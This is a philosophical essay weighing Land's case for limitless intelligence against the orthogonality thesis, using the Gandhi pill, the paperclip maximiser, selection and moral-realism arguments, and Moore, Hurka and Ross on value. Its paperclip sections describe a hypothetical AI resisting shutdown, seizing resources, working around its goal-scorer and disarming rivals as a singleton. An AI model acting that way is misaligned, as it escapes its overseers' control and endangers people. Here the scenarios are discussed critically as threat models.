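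Suppose Gandhi could also use a slower method, such as several years of study with frank friends. It would raise his score only to 70, but his values would have a 95% chance of surviving. This method scores 0.95 × 70 = 66.5, which beats the pill. The pill would be better only if his values had more than about a 74% chance of surviving it. Land leaves out the other options, which matters because at 70% Gandhi should take the pill if his only alternative is to do nothing, but not if he can use the slower method.

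The score of 0 may be too high. If Gandhi's values changed, he might use his new intelligence against everything he now cares about, rather than do nothing. If he scores that outcome at −100, the pill is worth only 63 − 30 = 33, which is worse than staying as he is. The slower method is still worth 66.5 − 5 = 61.5.

These numbers are all invented, and the 70% is especially hard to justify when nobody can foresee the change. Still, Gandhi might be able to estimate how likely a change is without knowing what it would be. Parents can't predict what their child will believe at forty, but they can reasonably expect the child not to become a murderer. If Gandhi can't make even a rough estimate, the calculation gives him no reason either to take the pill or to refuse it.

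The example also assumes that values either survive or don't. In an exchange with Dai about what happens to values when someone's picture of the world changes, jessicata pointed out that some concepts in old physics theories had no exact equivalent in the new ones, which did more than add detail. Values that depend on such concepts need some warping to fit the new picture.

A medieval widow might pay for masses to shorten her husband's time in purgatory. If she stops believing in purgatory, she can't keep wanting exactly the same thing. She might look after his grave or spend the money on other widows, and it isn't obvious which would be more faithful to what she wanted before. If Gandhi's values changed like this, he might not be able to tell whether they had survived.

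### Whose values should do the scoring?

Land would probably reject these calculations because they evaluate the pill by Gandhi's present values. The pill might improve those values, so counting every change to them as a loss assumes that they need no improvement.

This is a serious objection. A slave owner offered the same pill might fear that it would make him see slavery as monstrous and free everyone on his estate. That would be a disaster by his present values, so he would give it a low score and refuse the pill, even though most of us would want him to take it.

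But we can't solve the problem by judging the pills by the values a person would have afterwards. If Gandhi took the murder pill, he would then approve of killing, and might well be pleased he had taken it. So if he followed a rule of trusting his later values, he would take both pills.

The same difficulty affects the commenter lumpenspace's reply to Dai. Lumpenspace argues that our early human ancestors could not have understood or shared our values, and that we should consider ourselves lucky they didn't hold back from becoming more intelligent. We may well be glad, but we are judging the change by values it helped to produce. If our ancestors had turned into creatures who loved only war, those creatures would be glad of the change too.

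Judging between the old values and the new ones without favouring either would require some fact about what is valuable. Jessicata roughly accepts that there are facts about what everyone should value and that advanced civilisations tend to discover them, which is one of six possible views of ethics Dai had set out. If this view is right, some changes to Gandhi's values would be corrections, and he shouldn't count them as losses.

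Suppose half of the possible changes to Gandhi's values would be corrections, and that a corrected Gandhi would do as much good as one whose values had been right from the start. The other half would still score 0. The pill's expected score then rises by 0.15 × 90 = 13.5 points, while the slower method's rises by only 0.025 × 70 = 1.75, because it is less likely to change his values.

| | Every change scores 0 | Every change scores −100 | Half of changes are corrections, the rest score 0 |
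|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as he is | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Slower method | 66.5 | 61.5 | 68.25 |
| Pill | 63 | 33 | 76.5 |

The pill is now the better choice. If anything, the table understates the case for it, because a Gandhi who stays as he is still scores 40 even if his present values are mistaken. With these numbers, the pill beats the slower method if more than about 15% of changes would be corrections. If the other changes score −100 instead of 0, that threshold rises to about 59%.

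Land therefore has a reasonable case for the pill if greater intelligence usually corrects people's values, but his argument that refusing the pill is self-contradictory gives us no reason to think it does. We also can't infer from the orthogonality thesis, even if it is true, how often a given pill would improve a given person's values, and Dai is very uncertain whether the thesis is true.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a similar problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which is about choices that change the person who makes them. People who have never had a child can't fully know what it will be like to have one, and having one may change what they care about most. They can ask parents, but parents' answers reflect preferences that parenthood may have given them. Paul also imagines being invited to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires say it is wonderful,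 and that you can't understand what it is like while you are human.

Paul argues that we can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining what each life would be like and picking the one we prefer. We can instead ask whether we want to discover what the new life would be like and who we would become. This desire resembles the will-to-think, and someone might take Land's pill because of it. But Paul doesn't assume that the new preferences would be better than the old ones, so someone who doesn't want to find out can reasonably refuse.

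Paul's approach is also most convincing when the choice mainly affects the person making it. Gandhi refuses the murder pill because of what he would do to other people, and he has the same worry about Land's pill. Curiosity about who he would become doesn't seem a good enough reason to expose them to a 30% chance that he would stop caring about them.

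## The paperclip maximiser and whether a great intellect can keep a stupid goal

Land's pill would make Gandhi much more intelligent and might change what he wants. The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine that also becomes much more intelligent but keeps exactly the goal it started with.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the paperclip maximiser while discussing how a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, could go wrong. Its builders might deliberately make it serve only themselves. A well-meaning team might also mistakenly give it the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

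Suppose the machine starts by running one factory. It finds a cheaper supplier of wire, then works out that a cleverer machine would find better ways to make paperclips, so it improves its own design. It needs metal and energy, so it acquires as much of both as it can. Eventually the owner decides there are enough paperclips and tries to switch it off. The machine has already taken precautions against this, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts all these steps, and none requires the machine to dislike anyone.

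The encyclopaedia-style entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal stirs little emotion. If the goal were to cure cancer, readers would start to wonder whether a cure might be worth a few deaths. According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom also wanted to expose our habit of picturing superintelligent machines as very clever maths nerds, who would eventually get bored with paperclips.

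The paperclip maximiser is a problem for anyone who thinks that becoming more intelligent is good in itself. It belongs in the same cell of the table as the physicist who tries to break their own best theory, because its intelligence is high and still rising. Every upgrade it made on the way to destroying the world was good by the standard of Land's "Intelligence and the Good". Land avoids this conclusion by arguing that such a machine is not a realistic prospect.

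The maximiser isn't stupid in Golob's sense either, since its concepts serve its goal very well. Its goal is "stupid" only in the ordinary sense that almost nobody else can see the point of it.

### Bostrom's argument for orthogonality

In the 2012 paper where he named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any goal. There are some exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

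Bostrom's argument starts from his definition of intelligence, which covers planning but not aims. A good planner can tell you what will happen if you melt down the railways, and the quickest way to do it, but not whether to want it done. Bostrom thinks it would be enough for his argument if a mind could have a standing desire strong enough to override all its others, because the mind would then act on that desire however intelligent it was.

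Some philosophers believe that reason can overrule any desire. Bostrom replies that a machine might be built so differently from us that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires, and still be good at planning. If these philosophers insist that a machine with a pointless goal would be irrational, he can agree, because his claim is about intelligence rather than rationality. He says the same about Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

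Bostrom adds that a pointless goal might be easier to build than a good one. A programmer could probably specify "count the grains of sand on this island" more easily than "do what is best for people", because nobody has managed to write down what is best for people.

Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by imagining that aliens offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. We can already ask how many paperclips a plan would produce and search for plans that would produce more. A machine could do the same and carry out the best plan without anybody paying it.

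This seems a good argument that a paperclip maximiser is possible. It doesn't tell us how likely one is. It is possible to roll a hundred sixes in a row, too. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, on which there can be arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal, from a strong form, on which a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. One way to make the strong form precise is to measure the length of the shortest program for each part of a mind:

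length of the whole mind ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

If this is right, all goals of the same length are equally easy to add to a mind. But if some goals can reuse machinery that an intelligent mind already has, they will be easier to add than the formula predicts, and we should expect to see them more often.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by lumpenspace defending Land, draws a similar distinction. Lumpenspace accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a genius paperclip maximiser could exist, but rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that pointless goals remain a plausible result when real minds train, compete and modify themselves. Some defenders of Bostrom complain that nobody holds the second claim, but people do slide from "it could want anything" to "it will probably want something pointless", and the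 latter needs its own evidence.

### Goals depend on concepts

Jessica Taylor, who reviewed Land's book under the name jessicata, proposed in 2024 that as minds become more intelligent, their goals tend to change but don't all end up in the same place. If intelligence and goals were fully independent, they would be at right angles. Land believes that they lie on a diagonal, so that goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks that both pictures are wrong and that the real relation is somewhere in between, and calls this the obliqueness thesis.

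Taylor's main argument goes like this:

1. A mind has to state its goal in terms of the things it believes exist.
2. As it learns, it changes its mind about what exists.
3. Its old goal may then have no exact equivalent, so it has to settle what the goal now means.
4. Learning therefore tends to change goals, and intelligence and goals are not independent.

A paperclip maximiser might have the same problem as the medieval widow who stopped believing in purgatory. At first it counts bent pieces of wire that hold sheets of paper together. Later it understands matter so well that it can build a working clip out of a few thousand atoms, and it has to decide whether a clip too small to hold any paper counts. Once it has used up the last tree, there is no paper left to hold, and it has to decide whether it has been making paperclips or only small pieces of bent metal. Taylor suggests that paperclips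 matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence. A rabbit has no idea of a paperclip, and a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics might find it a very odd category.

But concepts sometimes survive a change of theory. People wanted gold for thousands of years before anyone knew what an atom was, and they still wanted it after scientists discovered that gold is the element with 79 protons. The discovery just gave them a better way to spot fakes. It's hard to say in advance whether "paperclip" would be more like "gold" or "purgatory". And if the maximiser did have to revise its goal, it could settle on the tiny clips, which would be no better for us than the large ones.

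Taylor also argues that thinking makes values more consistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they prefer. If they start with tea, they will pay for juice, then for coffee, then for tea, and end up with the same drink and three pence less. An intelligent person would notice this and change at least one preference. People who think about ethics for a long time also tend to drop distinctions that come to seem arbitrary, such as whether a copy of you is made of the same atoms.

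Intelligence can affect values in this way, which makes some combinations of the two unlikely. But it gives the maximiser little reason to change its goal, because "more paperclips are always better" is already consistent, more so than most people's values.

Taylor also argues that a mind's beliefs are hard to separate from its values. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain. Getting wet would be worth −10 to her, and carrying an umbrella is worth −2 whatever the weather. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, but anything that happens in the rain matters half as much to him as it does to Ana.

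| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, no umbrella | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Ana, umbrella | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ben, no umbrella | −5 | 0 | −3⅓ |
| Ben, umbrella | −1 | −2 | −1⅓ |

Ben's expected scores are exactly two-thirds of Ana's, so both take an umbrella. If all their other scores differ in the same way, they will agree on every other choice that depends on the weather. This works because an agent of this kind multiplies the probability of each situation by the value of what happens in it. If we double a situation's probability, halve the value of what happens in it, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1, the agent's choices stay the same. Nobody can tell from Ana's choices alone whether she has her own beliefs and values or Ben's. Since beliefs depend on intelligence, Taylor infers that values probably do too.

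Taylor seems right to consider this argument weaker than some of the others. It shows that an observer can't separate Ana's beliefs from her values by watching what she does. She might still store them separately, and a programmer who built a machine like Ana could look inside and see which was which. Taylor points out that human brains don't seem to keep the two neatly apart, but engineers don't have to copy them.

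The obliqueness thesis leaves open how much goals depend on intelligence. Taylor's rough guess is that the relationship is only about three degrees off Land's diagonal, but Taylor admits that it's unclear what question this answers. Dai replied that if superintelligent minds don't all end up with the same values, it matters as much as ever which values they end up with. Taylor thinks it matters less, because we would have less influence over the outcome and our values would need translating before a superintelligence could use them. Dai's argument is stronger in the case of the maximiser, because even if no mind can keep its first goal unchanged, some of the goals it might change to would be terrible.

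### Would minds that seek intelligence win?

Land's post "Against Orthogonality" starts from AI researcher Steve Omohundro's list of widely useful subgoals, which resembles Bostrom's and includes efficiency and creativity. Most people who accept the list regard these subgoals as means. Land makes the bolder claim, in a passage that Pollack quotes, that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He thinks the greatest of them is the drive to become more intelligent.

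Pollack agrees that goals bring subgoals. If he wants to read *Hamlet*, he first has to learn to read. This example is awkward for Land, though, because someone who learns to read so they can read *Hamlet* normally still wants to read it afterwards.

In "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that a superintelligence wouldn't behave like this. He says that thinking is something a mind does to itself and has to want to do. A mind driven to work on itself would sooner or later work on its goals, so he finds it laughable that it would serve an outside command forever. He also argues from history that such control fails. Evolution selected for creatures that spread their genes but produced people who use contraception, and Moses had about as little success in controlling people with his commandments.

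Taylor's review points out that Yudkowsky uses the same fact about evolution to argue that it will be hard to give an AI the goals we want. Both men can cite it because it shows only that a mind may abandon the goal that shaped it, not what the mind will want instead. People who stopped caring about their genes did not all start caring about intelligence, and many took up other interests, such as golf.

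In a 2026 discussion of lumpenspace's essay, Taylor described how a machine might escape its original goal. One part of its mind could score possible futures by a simple rule, such as counting the paperclips in them. If the other parts got smarter and the scoring part didn't, they might develop their own aims and learn to work around it, much as people have learned to enjoy sex without having children. This is plausible for some designs. Land makes a stronger claim in "Stupid Monsters", that a paperclip maximiser is impossible in theory. According to the review, his argument for this isn't strong, but nobody knows how to build a stable maximiser on purpose.

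Lumpenspace's essay adds the idea that a pointless goal is expensive to keep. Lumpenspace lists five things that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would have to do:

- It would have to learn enough science, economics and strategy to defeat everyone else.
- It would have to keep a usable idea of a paperclip while its picture of the world changed completely.
- It would have to go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it wanted them only because of an accident.
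- It would have to turn down changes to itself that would make its motives more useful.
- It would have to hold off rivals that cared directly about becoming more capable.

The argument is that keeping a goal takes effort, which a rival that simply wanted more intelligence could spend on becoming more intelligent. Suppose two machines grow at the same rate, except that the maximiser uses 1% of its resources in every period to keep its goal. After 100 periods it has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what its rival has. After 500 it has less than 1%, and has presumably lost.

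Lumpenspace explicitly allows that the winner could be cold, dangerous and indifferent to whether we survive. The essay claims only that it would not use the stars to make paperclips when it could use them to become more capable.

Keeping its goal might not set the maximiser back by 1% every time. It doesn't need to make any paperclips while the competition lasts. It can do what its rival does, such as studying physics, building better computers and guarding its borders, because all of this will let it make more paperclips later. It doesn't have to settle what a paperclip is until it begins production. It could store its instructions, protect them from tampering, and come back to them in a billion years. This would take some resources, but most of that burden needn't grow with each period, so the rival's advantage might stay small.

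Lumpenspace knows this reply and answers that competition also tests whether a mind's motives hold up when it reflects on itself and meets things it didn't expect. That's fair, but a machine that wants intelligence faces the same test. It has to decide what counts as intelligence as its understanding changes, and people have long disagreed about that. It will also learn that it wants intelligence only because of how its ancestors competed. If learning where a goal came from is a reason to drop it, that applies to this goal too.

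The selection argument has another difficulty. Suppose an enemy fleet arrives while a machine is halfway through proving a theorem. The machine would do better to stop and build weapons. It would stop at once if it cared about intelligence only as a way to win, but it might be tempted to finish the proof if it loved intelligence for its own sake. Competition rewards minds for seeking intelligence only as far as it helps them win, which means treating it as a means. So even if every surviving mind were brilliant and always learning, it wouldn't follow that any of them wanted intelligence for its own sake.

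Competition may not favour intelligence everywhere. A commenter on lumpenspace's essay mentioned ants, which thrive without much of it. Small programs that replicated using few resources, changed quickly and copied useful tricks from one another might overwhelm a few very clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is probably true of ants, but bacteria have survived our long efforts to get rid of them.

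Land points out that large, independent brains were absent until a few million years ago, and he takes this as a sign that evolution could not easily keep a powerful mind working to spread its genes. One critic in the 2026 discussion offered a simpler explanation. Brains use a lot of energy, and an animal that can't learn from others has to work out everything for itself, so it may not gain enough from a large brain to make up for that energy.

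### What if one machine wins early?

Competition can also end if a paperclip maximiser gains a decisive lead. It could then disarm all its rivals, and after that it could be inefficient without losing to them. People who write about AI call an agent with no serious rivals a singleton. Lumpenspace calls this possibility "the real crux" and admits that such a machine might need to win only once.

The essay's answer is that a singleton could not relax, because it would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and stop its own descendants from rebelling, all of which takes intelligence. But the maximiser in the thought experiment is already assumed to be intelligent. These tasks give it a reason to stay intelligent and no reason to stop wanting paperclips. With no rivals left to punish it for keeping its goal, it could even bear the 1%.

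Land has particular trouble with this objection because he believes nothing escapes Darwinian selection. Taylor asks why a sufficiently good system of government couldn't escape it. Land wants states to learn the lessons of competition in advance, without fighting every battle. If one state became good enough at this, nobody could gain by leaving it or fighting it, and selection between states would end. But Taylor also finds it hard to imagine how a machine with a goal fixed by humans could prevail in a world full of competing agents, so the maximiser would have to gain its lead before there were many of them.

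Lumpenspace says it would count against the selection argument if AI systems kept their literal training goals as their understanding of the world changed, or if systems that could modify themselves reliably protected whatever goals they had inherited. It would also count against the argument if minds that sought intelligence regularly lost to minds with narrow goals in complicated environments. These are useful tests, and researchers could run small versions of them. The results would be evidence about what minds will come to want, but they couldn't show whether it would be good for minds to want it.

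Another forecast is based on where AI comes from rather than on competition. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that orthogonality is possible in the abstract but calls it "almost certainly wrong" as a prediction about superintelligences descended from language models. It argues that these systems will carry the deep structure of human values, and that complex systems tend towards cooperation.

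A machine that learned from human writing would know a lot about human values, and it might adopt some of them. But that writing includes the diaries of torturers as well as the letters of nurses, and the argument holds only if the machine adopts the nurses' values. Cooperation also depends on each side having something to offer. Farmers have good reason to cooperate at harvest time because they need one another's help, and a singleton that could do all the harvesting itself would have no such reason.

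### Would a superintelligence discover what is good?

Neither competition nor training guarantees good goals, but perhaps intelligence does so more directly. A superintelligence would be better than us at physics and mathematics. If there are truths about what is good, it should be better at finding those too, and once it found them it might lose interest in paperclips. Yudkowsky believed something like this when he was young. The argument has four steps:

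1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a view that philosophers call moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Having discovered them, it would act on them.
4. Therefore it would not turn the world into paperclips.

In the abstract of his original paperclip paper, Bostrom comes close to accepting the second step. He writes that a superintelligence could easily surpass us in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would choose its original motives. So he allows that the maximiser might understand ethics better than any human and still act only to make paperclips.

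A blogger who defends the argument gives its first step a 92.5% chance of holding. They are 85% confident in moral realism. They also argue that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died, and we can safely act as if realism were true. They give this wager a 50% chance of working, so the chance that realism is false and the wager fails is 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the blogger goes on to call 92.5% the chance that moral realism is true. That chance is still 85%. The other 7.5 percentage points come from cases in which there are no moral truths for the machine to discover, and it still makes its paperclips in those cases. According to the wager, nobody would then have any reason to mind, but that doesn't make the machine less likely to make them.

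The wager is also doubtful in itself. Many people who reject moral realism think morality depends on human feelings or agreements. A mother who believes this can still be horrified by the thought of her daughter's death, and she would be puzzled to hear that the death doesn't matter because no fact outside human minds makes it matter.

The blogger is about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis. If moral realism has an 85% chance of being true, and the thesis fails only if this argument succeeds, then the blogger must think that, if there are moral truths, a superintelligence has roughly a 59% chance (0.5 ÷ 0.85) of discovering them and acting on them. Most of the disagreement is about this probability.

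The blogger argues for a high figure on the grounds that a machine able to take over the world would have to reason well about everything. It would know calculus and understand that there can't be a married bachelor. It would be strange if it grasped these abstract truths but missed the fact that suffering is bad. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related point. To deceive us, a paperclip maximiser would have to master human moral philosophy, yet it would never use what it had learned to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is "trivial".

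Ethics differs from calculus, however. A machine that got calculus wrong would build rockets that exploded, so it would have to correct its mistake or make fewer paperclips. It is hard to see what similar mistake it would make if it didn't believe that suffering was bad. It would need to know that *people* believe this in order to predict what they will do, but holding the belief itself wouldn't help it build rockets.

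A philosopher who replied to the blogger doubted that reasoning alone leads to moral truth, and compared possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres. Each centre is a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning moves us along a strand towards greater coherence, and therefore towards one of the centres, but nothing marks which centre is true. A machine whose initial beliefs favoured paperclips might reason flawlessly and arrive at a coherent set of beliefs in which paperclips are what matters. The blogger disagrees, because reasoning sometimes seems to let us grasp a new truth instead of just tidying up our old beliefs. Moral insight can feel like that, but so can some moral mistakes, which makes the feeling hard to rely on.

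Even if the machine found out what is good, philosophers disagree about whether that knowledge would make it want to do good. Some think that anyone who sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong must have at least some motive to avoid it, and that a person who claims to believe it but has no such motive doesn't really understand the word "wrong". Others think a person can fully understand that something is wrong and not care at all.

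The blogger uses Parfit's man to support the first group, arguing that if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. But the man isn't missing any information. He already knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much, that it will be his, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. We can still call him irrational, as Parfit did, but then "rational" means something like "caring about the right things". If we build that into the meaning of superintelligence, a superintelligence will have good goals, but only by definition. A machine that planned just as well but didn't care about the right things could still take over the world.

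The view that moral knowledge always motivates has the same problem. If it is correct, a machine with no concern for suffering doesn't fully know that suffering is bad. But the machine might know everything else, including where people feel pain, what they will do to avoid it and what they say about it, and that would be enough to make paperclips. On most versions of the view, moral knowledge also guarantees only a slight motive to be good, which a very strong desire for paperclips could outweigh.

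The moral-knowledge argument has some merit. Perhaps a mind that understood pain well enough couldn't help caring about it, and nobody has shown otherwise. But someone who finds each step fairly likely should still worry about the conclusion. The blogger does, and puts the risk that AI will end humanity at about 8%. Even if the argument worked, it might not save us, because the moral truth might require replacing us with something happier.

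### Where the value comes in

These arguments concern what intelligent minds will want. To get from there to the claim that more intelligence is good, Land's supporters need something else. In the 2026 discussion, a critic tried to work out what it was, and Taylor restated the argument like this:

1. For many goals, making a mind serve that goal would prevent it from getting smarter.
2. Goodness comes from getting smarter.
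3. Therefore, for many goals, it is bad to make a mind serve them.

Taylor made an exception for the goal of becoming more intelligent, and perhaps for goals that fit very well with it.

The first premise is a claim about how minds work, and a paperclip maximiser is an apparent counterexample, since it would try to get smarter for most of its existence. Taylor answers that it would eventually have to choose between more intelligence and more paperclips, and if it really served paperclips it would choose the paperclips. It would then lack what Land calls the will-to-think, though this may not happen until near the end of the universe. So the premise is true for many goals if "prevent" means that the mind will stop trying to get smarter sooner or later, but much more doubtful if it means that the mind will stop soon.

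Even if we accept this premise, on its own it shows only that many goals limit how intelligent a mind will become. Many goals also limit how much moss a mind will grow, but nobody would conclude that those goals are bad unless they already believed that goodness comes from moss. The value judgment in the conclusion comes entirely from the second premise, which neither selection nor the obliqueness thesis supports.

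"Comes from" is also ambiguous. It could mean that good things exist because intelligent minds made or discovered them. Many do, including anaesthetics. But intelligent minds also invented the thumbscrew, and even if something produces good things, more of it isn't always better. Taylor mentions the possibility that intelligence is only one ingredient in good values, and that humans got the others by luck. If so, another mind could be far more intelligent than we are and have none of the other ingredients.

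The premise could instead mean that goodness consists of getting smarter. Then the argument would work, but it would assume what Land's supporters wanted to prove. It would also imply that any goal that keeps someone from getting smarter is bad. A mathematician who spends ten years of evenings looking after a disabled son learns less mathematics than they could have, but hardly anyone would call their goal bad.

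Lumpenspace offers some support for the second premise by arguing that a universe of paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are "dead residue", whereas growing intelligence is the only process we know of that can generate new value. The claim about paperclips is easy to accept, but the claim about intelligence makes it valuable for what it produces, so we would still need to know whether a given mind would produce anaesthetics or instruments of torture.

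Taylor claims only that intelligence is good other things being equal. Taylor finds "intelligence is good" more convincing than "human intelligence is good", and might value dogs as much as people if dogs were as clever. But when the critic asked about a mind that got smarter without limit, Taylor could imagine not wanting it to, for example if it was torturing people. The critic thinks greater intelligence is good in humans because of everything else that humans are, and that an explosion of machine intelligence probably wouldn't be good at all. They disagree about whether intelligence would have any value without people, but neither thinks it would always be good on balance.

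The prediction that minds devoted to intelligence will win doesn't support the second premise either. Suppose the prediction is wrong, and a paperclip maximiser gets an early lead, disarms its rivals and fills the galaxy with paperclips. If winning made a goal good, making paperclips would have been the right goal all along, a conclusion Land would strongly reject.

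## A universe full of intelligence with no people in it

Hardly anyone wants a galaxy full of paperclips. A galaxy whose machines spent all their time becoming more intelligent is harder to judge, and it is closer to what Land's supporters hope for. If intelligence is good in itself, that galaxy should be worth something even if nobody in it ever enjoys anything.

### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore asked what kinds of things "ought to exist for their own sakes". His test was to imagine a thing existing alone in the universe and ask whether its existence would be good. The test excludes the value of the thing's effects. A banknote fails because there would be nothing to buy with it. People easily mistake necessities, such as a decent income, for things that are good in themselves, and the test helps them notice the mistake.

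Moore made a similar comparison about beauty. He imagined one world full of mountains, rivers and sunsets, and another that was just a heap of filth, and supposed that nobody would ever see either. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. By the time he wrote *Ethics* (1912), he had changed his mind and held that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some feeling.

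Even in 1903, Moore didn't think unseen beauty was worth much. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he wrote that the most valuable things we can imagine are certain states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He thought knowledge had little or no value alone, but that these greater goods depended on it. For example, you can't love someone you know nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Hastings Rashdall, Franz Brentano and others had already defended similar views, though less forcefully.

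The test can detect intrinsic value but miss final value that depends on a thing's surroundings. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation would be just a pen if it existed alone in a universe where nobody had ever been a slave, yet a museum has good reason to treasure the real one for its own sake. So even if intelligence fails the test, it might still be good as an end when it belongs to a human life.

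### Three universes

In the first universe, machines fill a galaxy, and each generation designs a better one. They predict the deaths of stars and solve problems in an hour that their predecessors couldn't state. None of them feels anything, not even curiosity or satisfaction when a proof works.

The second universe is empty and always will be.

The third contains a few thousand villagers of modest intelligence. Most of them can't do long division, and they struggle to build a bridge that stays up. They are fond of one another, like singing, and are content most days.

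Most people would probably choose the villagers over the machines. But the villagers have friendship, music and pleasure as well as a little intelligence, so we can't tell from that choice whether intelligence is worth anything. We learn more by comparing the machines with the empty universe, since the machines have intelligence and very little else.

Someone who pictures the galaxy of machines usually imagines watching it, as if from a spaceship, and feels some awe. That awe can distort the comparison, because the machines' universe has no spectators to feel it. It may help to picture a dark warehouse where computers go on proving theorems after everyone who might have read them has died. Many people will then find it hard to say what would be lost if the power failed, though a mathematician might still think it a pity for the theorems to go unproved.

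Perhaps nothing could be so intelligent without feeling anything. In the 2026 discussion of lumpenspace's essay, Taylor complained that arguments about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like us but have no experiences, sometimes confuse what is easy to imagine with what is possible. Our machines, too, may be easy to imagine but impossible. But even if feeling always came with great intelligence, we still wouldn't know which of the two was valuable. Someone with frozen hands may want a fire only for its heat, though it also gives off light.

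### What hedonists, Hurka and Ross would say

Hedonists believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. For them, the machines' universe is worth exactly as much as the empty one, however fast the machines improve, and a universe containing one cat enjoying the sun would be better than either.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives intelligence more credit. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he argues that a good human life develops the capacities central to human nature, including the capacities to form well-founded beliefs and carry out plans. He doesn't count pleasure as part of what makes a life good in this sense. A belief is worth more if it explains a great deal, so understanding gravity is worth more than knowing how many hairs a particular dog has. A plan is worth more if it is far-reaching and organises many smaller aims.

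The machines seem to do very well by these standards. But in Hurka's theory the capacities matter because they are central to *human* nature, which the machines don't share. A perfectionist could say that these capacities are excellent wherever they occur, but would then need another reason why. People also disagree about whether something that feels nothing can have beliefs and aims, or only states that function like them.

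A perfectionist who welcomes the machines faces a further problem. If plans are valuable for how far they reach and how much they organise, then a plan to turn the galaxy into paperclips is a very good one. The perfectionist would have to say more about which plans are worth carrying out, and requiring that they come from intelligent minds won't exclude the paperclip maximiser.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross named four things as good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure and justice, meaning happiness in proportion to merit. He argued for knowledge by comparing two universes that have the same amounts of the other three. The people in one understand far more about the laws of nature, and Ross thought nobody could doubt that their universe is better.

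But both of his universes contain people. Ross also held that a universe without minds would contain nothing good, so his verdict on the machines depends on whether they have minds and really know things. If they do, their universe is better than the empty one. It may still be worse than the villagers', because Ross ranked virtue above knowledge and pleasure, and the villagers are sometimes kind to one another.

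Even if Ross would approve of the machines, he would be approving of their knowledge, not their intelligence. A brilliant machine that lost its memory every night would be as intelligent as the other machines but know far less. A less intelligent civilisation might take a million years to prove a theorem that the machines could prove in an afternoon, but it would then know the theorem too. Knowledge is an achievement, and intelligence is only one of the things that help a mind reach it, along with patience and good libraries.

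On Ross's view, then, intelligence has great instrumental value, and perhaps no other kind. Hurka comes closer to valuing intelligence itself, but he cares about developing and using our capacities, so a genius who slept through life would have very little of what he considers good.

### Does it matter that the machines are improving?

So far the comparison has been about having intelligence. To test whether moving towards more of it is good, imagine a universe of machines that lasts for four ages of equal length. Its level of intelligence is 1 in the first age, then 2, 3 and 4. A second universe goes through the same levels in reverse.

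| | First age | Second age | Third age | Fourth age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising universe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Falling universe | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The totals are the same, so if the rising universe is better, something about the direction must make it better. If people lived in the two universes, we would have an obvious reason to prefer the rising one, because children would have better prospects than their parents and nobody would have to watch their civilisation lose knowledge. The machines can't hope for progress or grieve over decline, so the order of the four numbers seems to matter much less, if at all.

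If the laws of physics limit how good a mind can get, the machines will eventually reach the best possible design and stop improving. For someone who cares only about whether intelligence is increasing, the universe would then stop having any value just when it became as intelligent as it could be. It seems more natural to say that the improvement was useful because of what the machines can now do, but this makes the improvement a means rather than something good in itself.

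### The case for welcoming successors

Several people have argued that we should be glad if more intelligent beings took our place. None of them uses the phrase "a dark warehouse", and it is fairer to consider their reasons with a more attractive example.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as our "mind children" in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought they would inherit our culture, as ordinary children inherit our genes, and then outgrow us. In *Robot* (1999), he recommended giving them every advantage and bowing out when we could no longer contribute. Good parents do roughly the same, and most people who love their children would be pleased, or at least try to be, if the children surpassed them.

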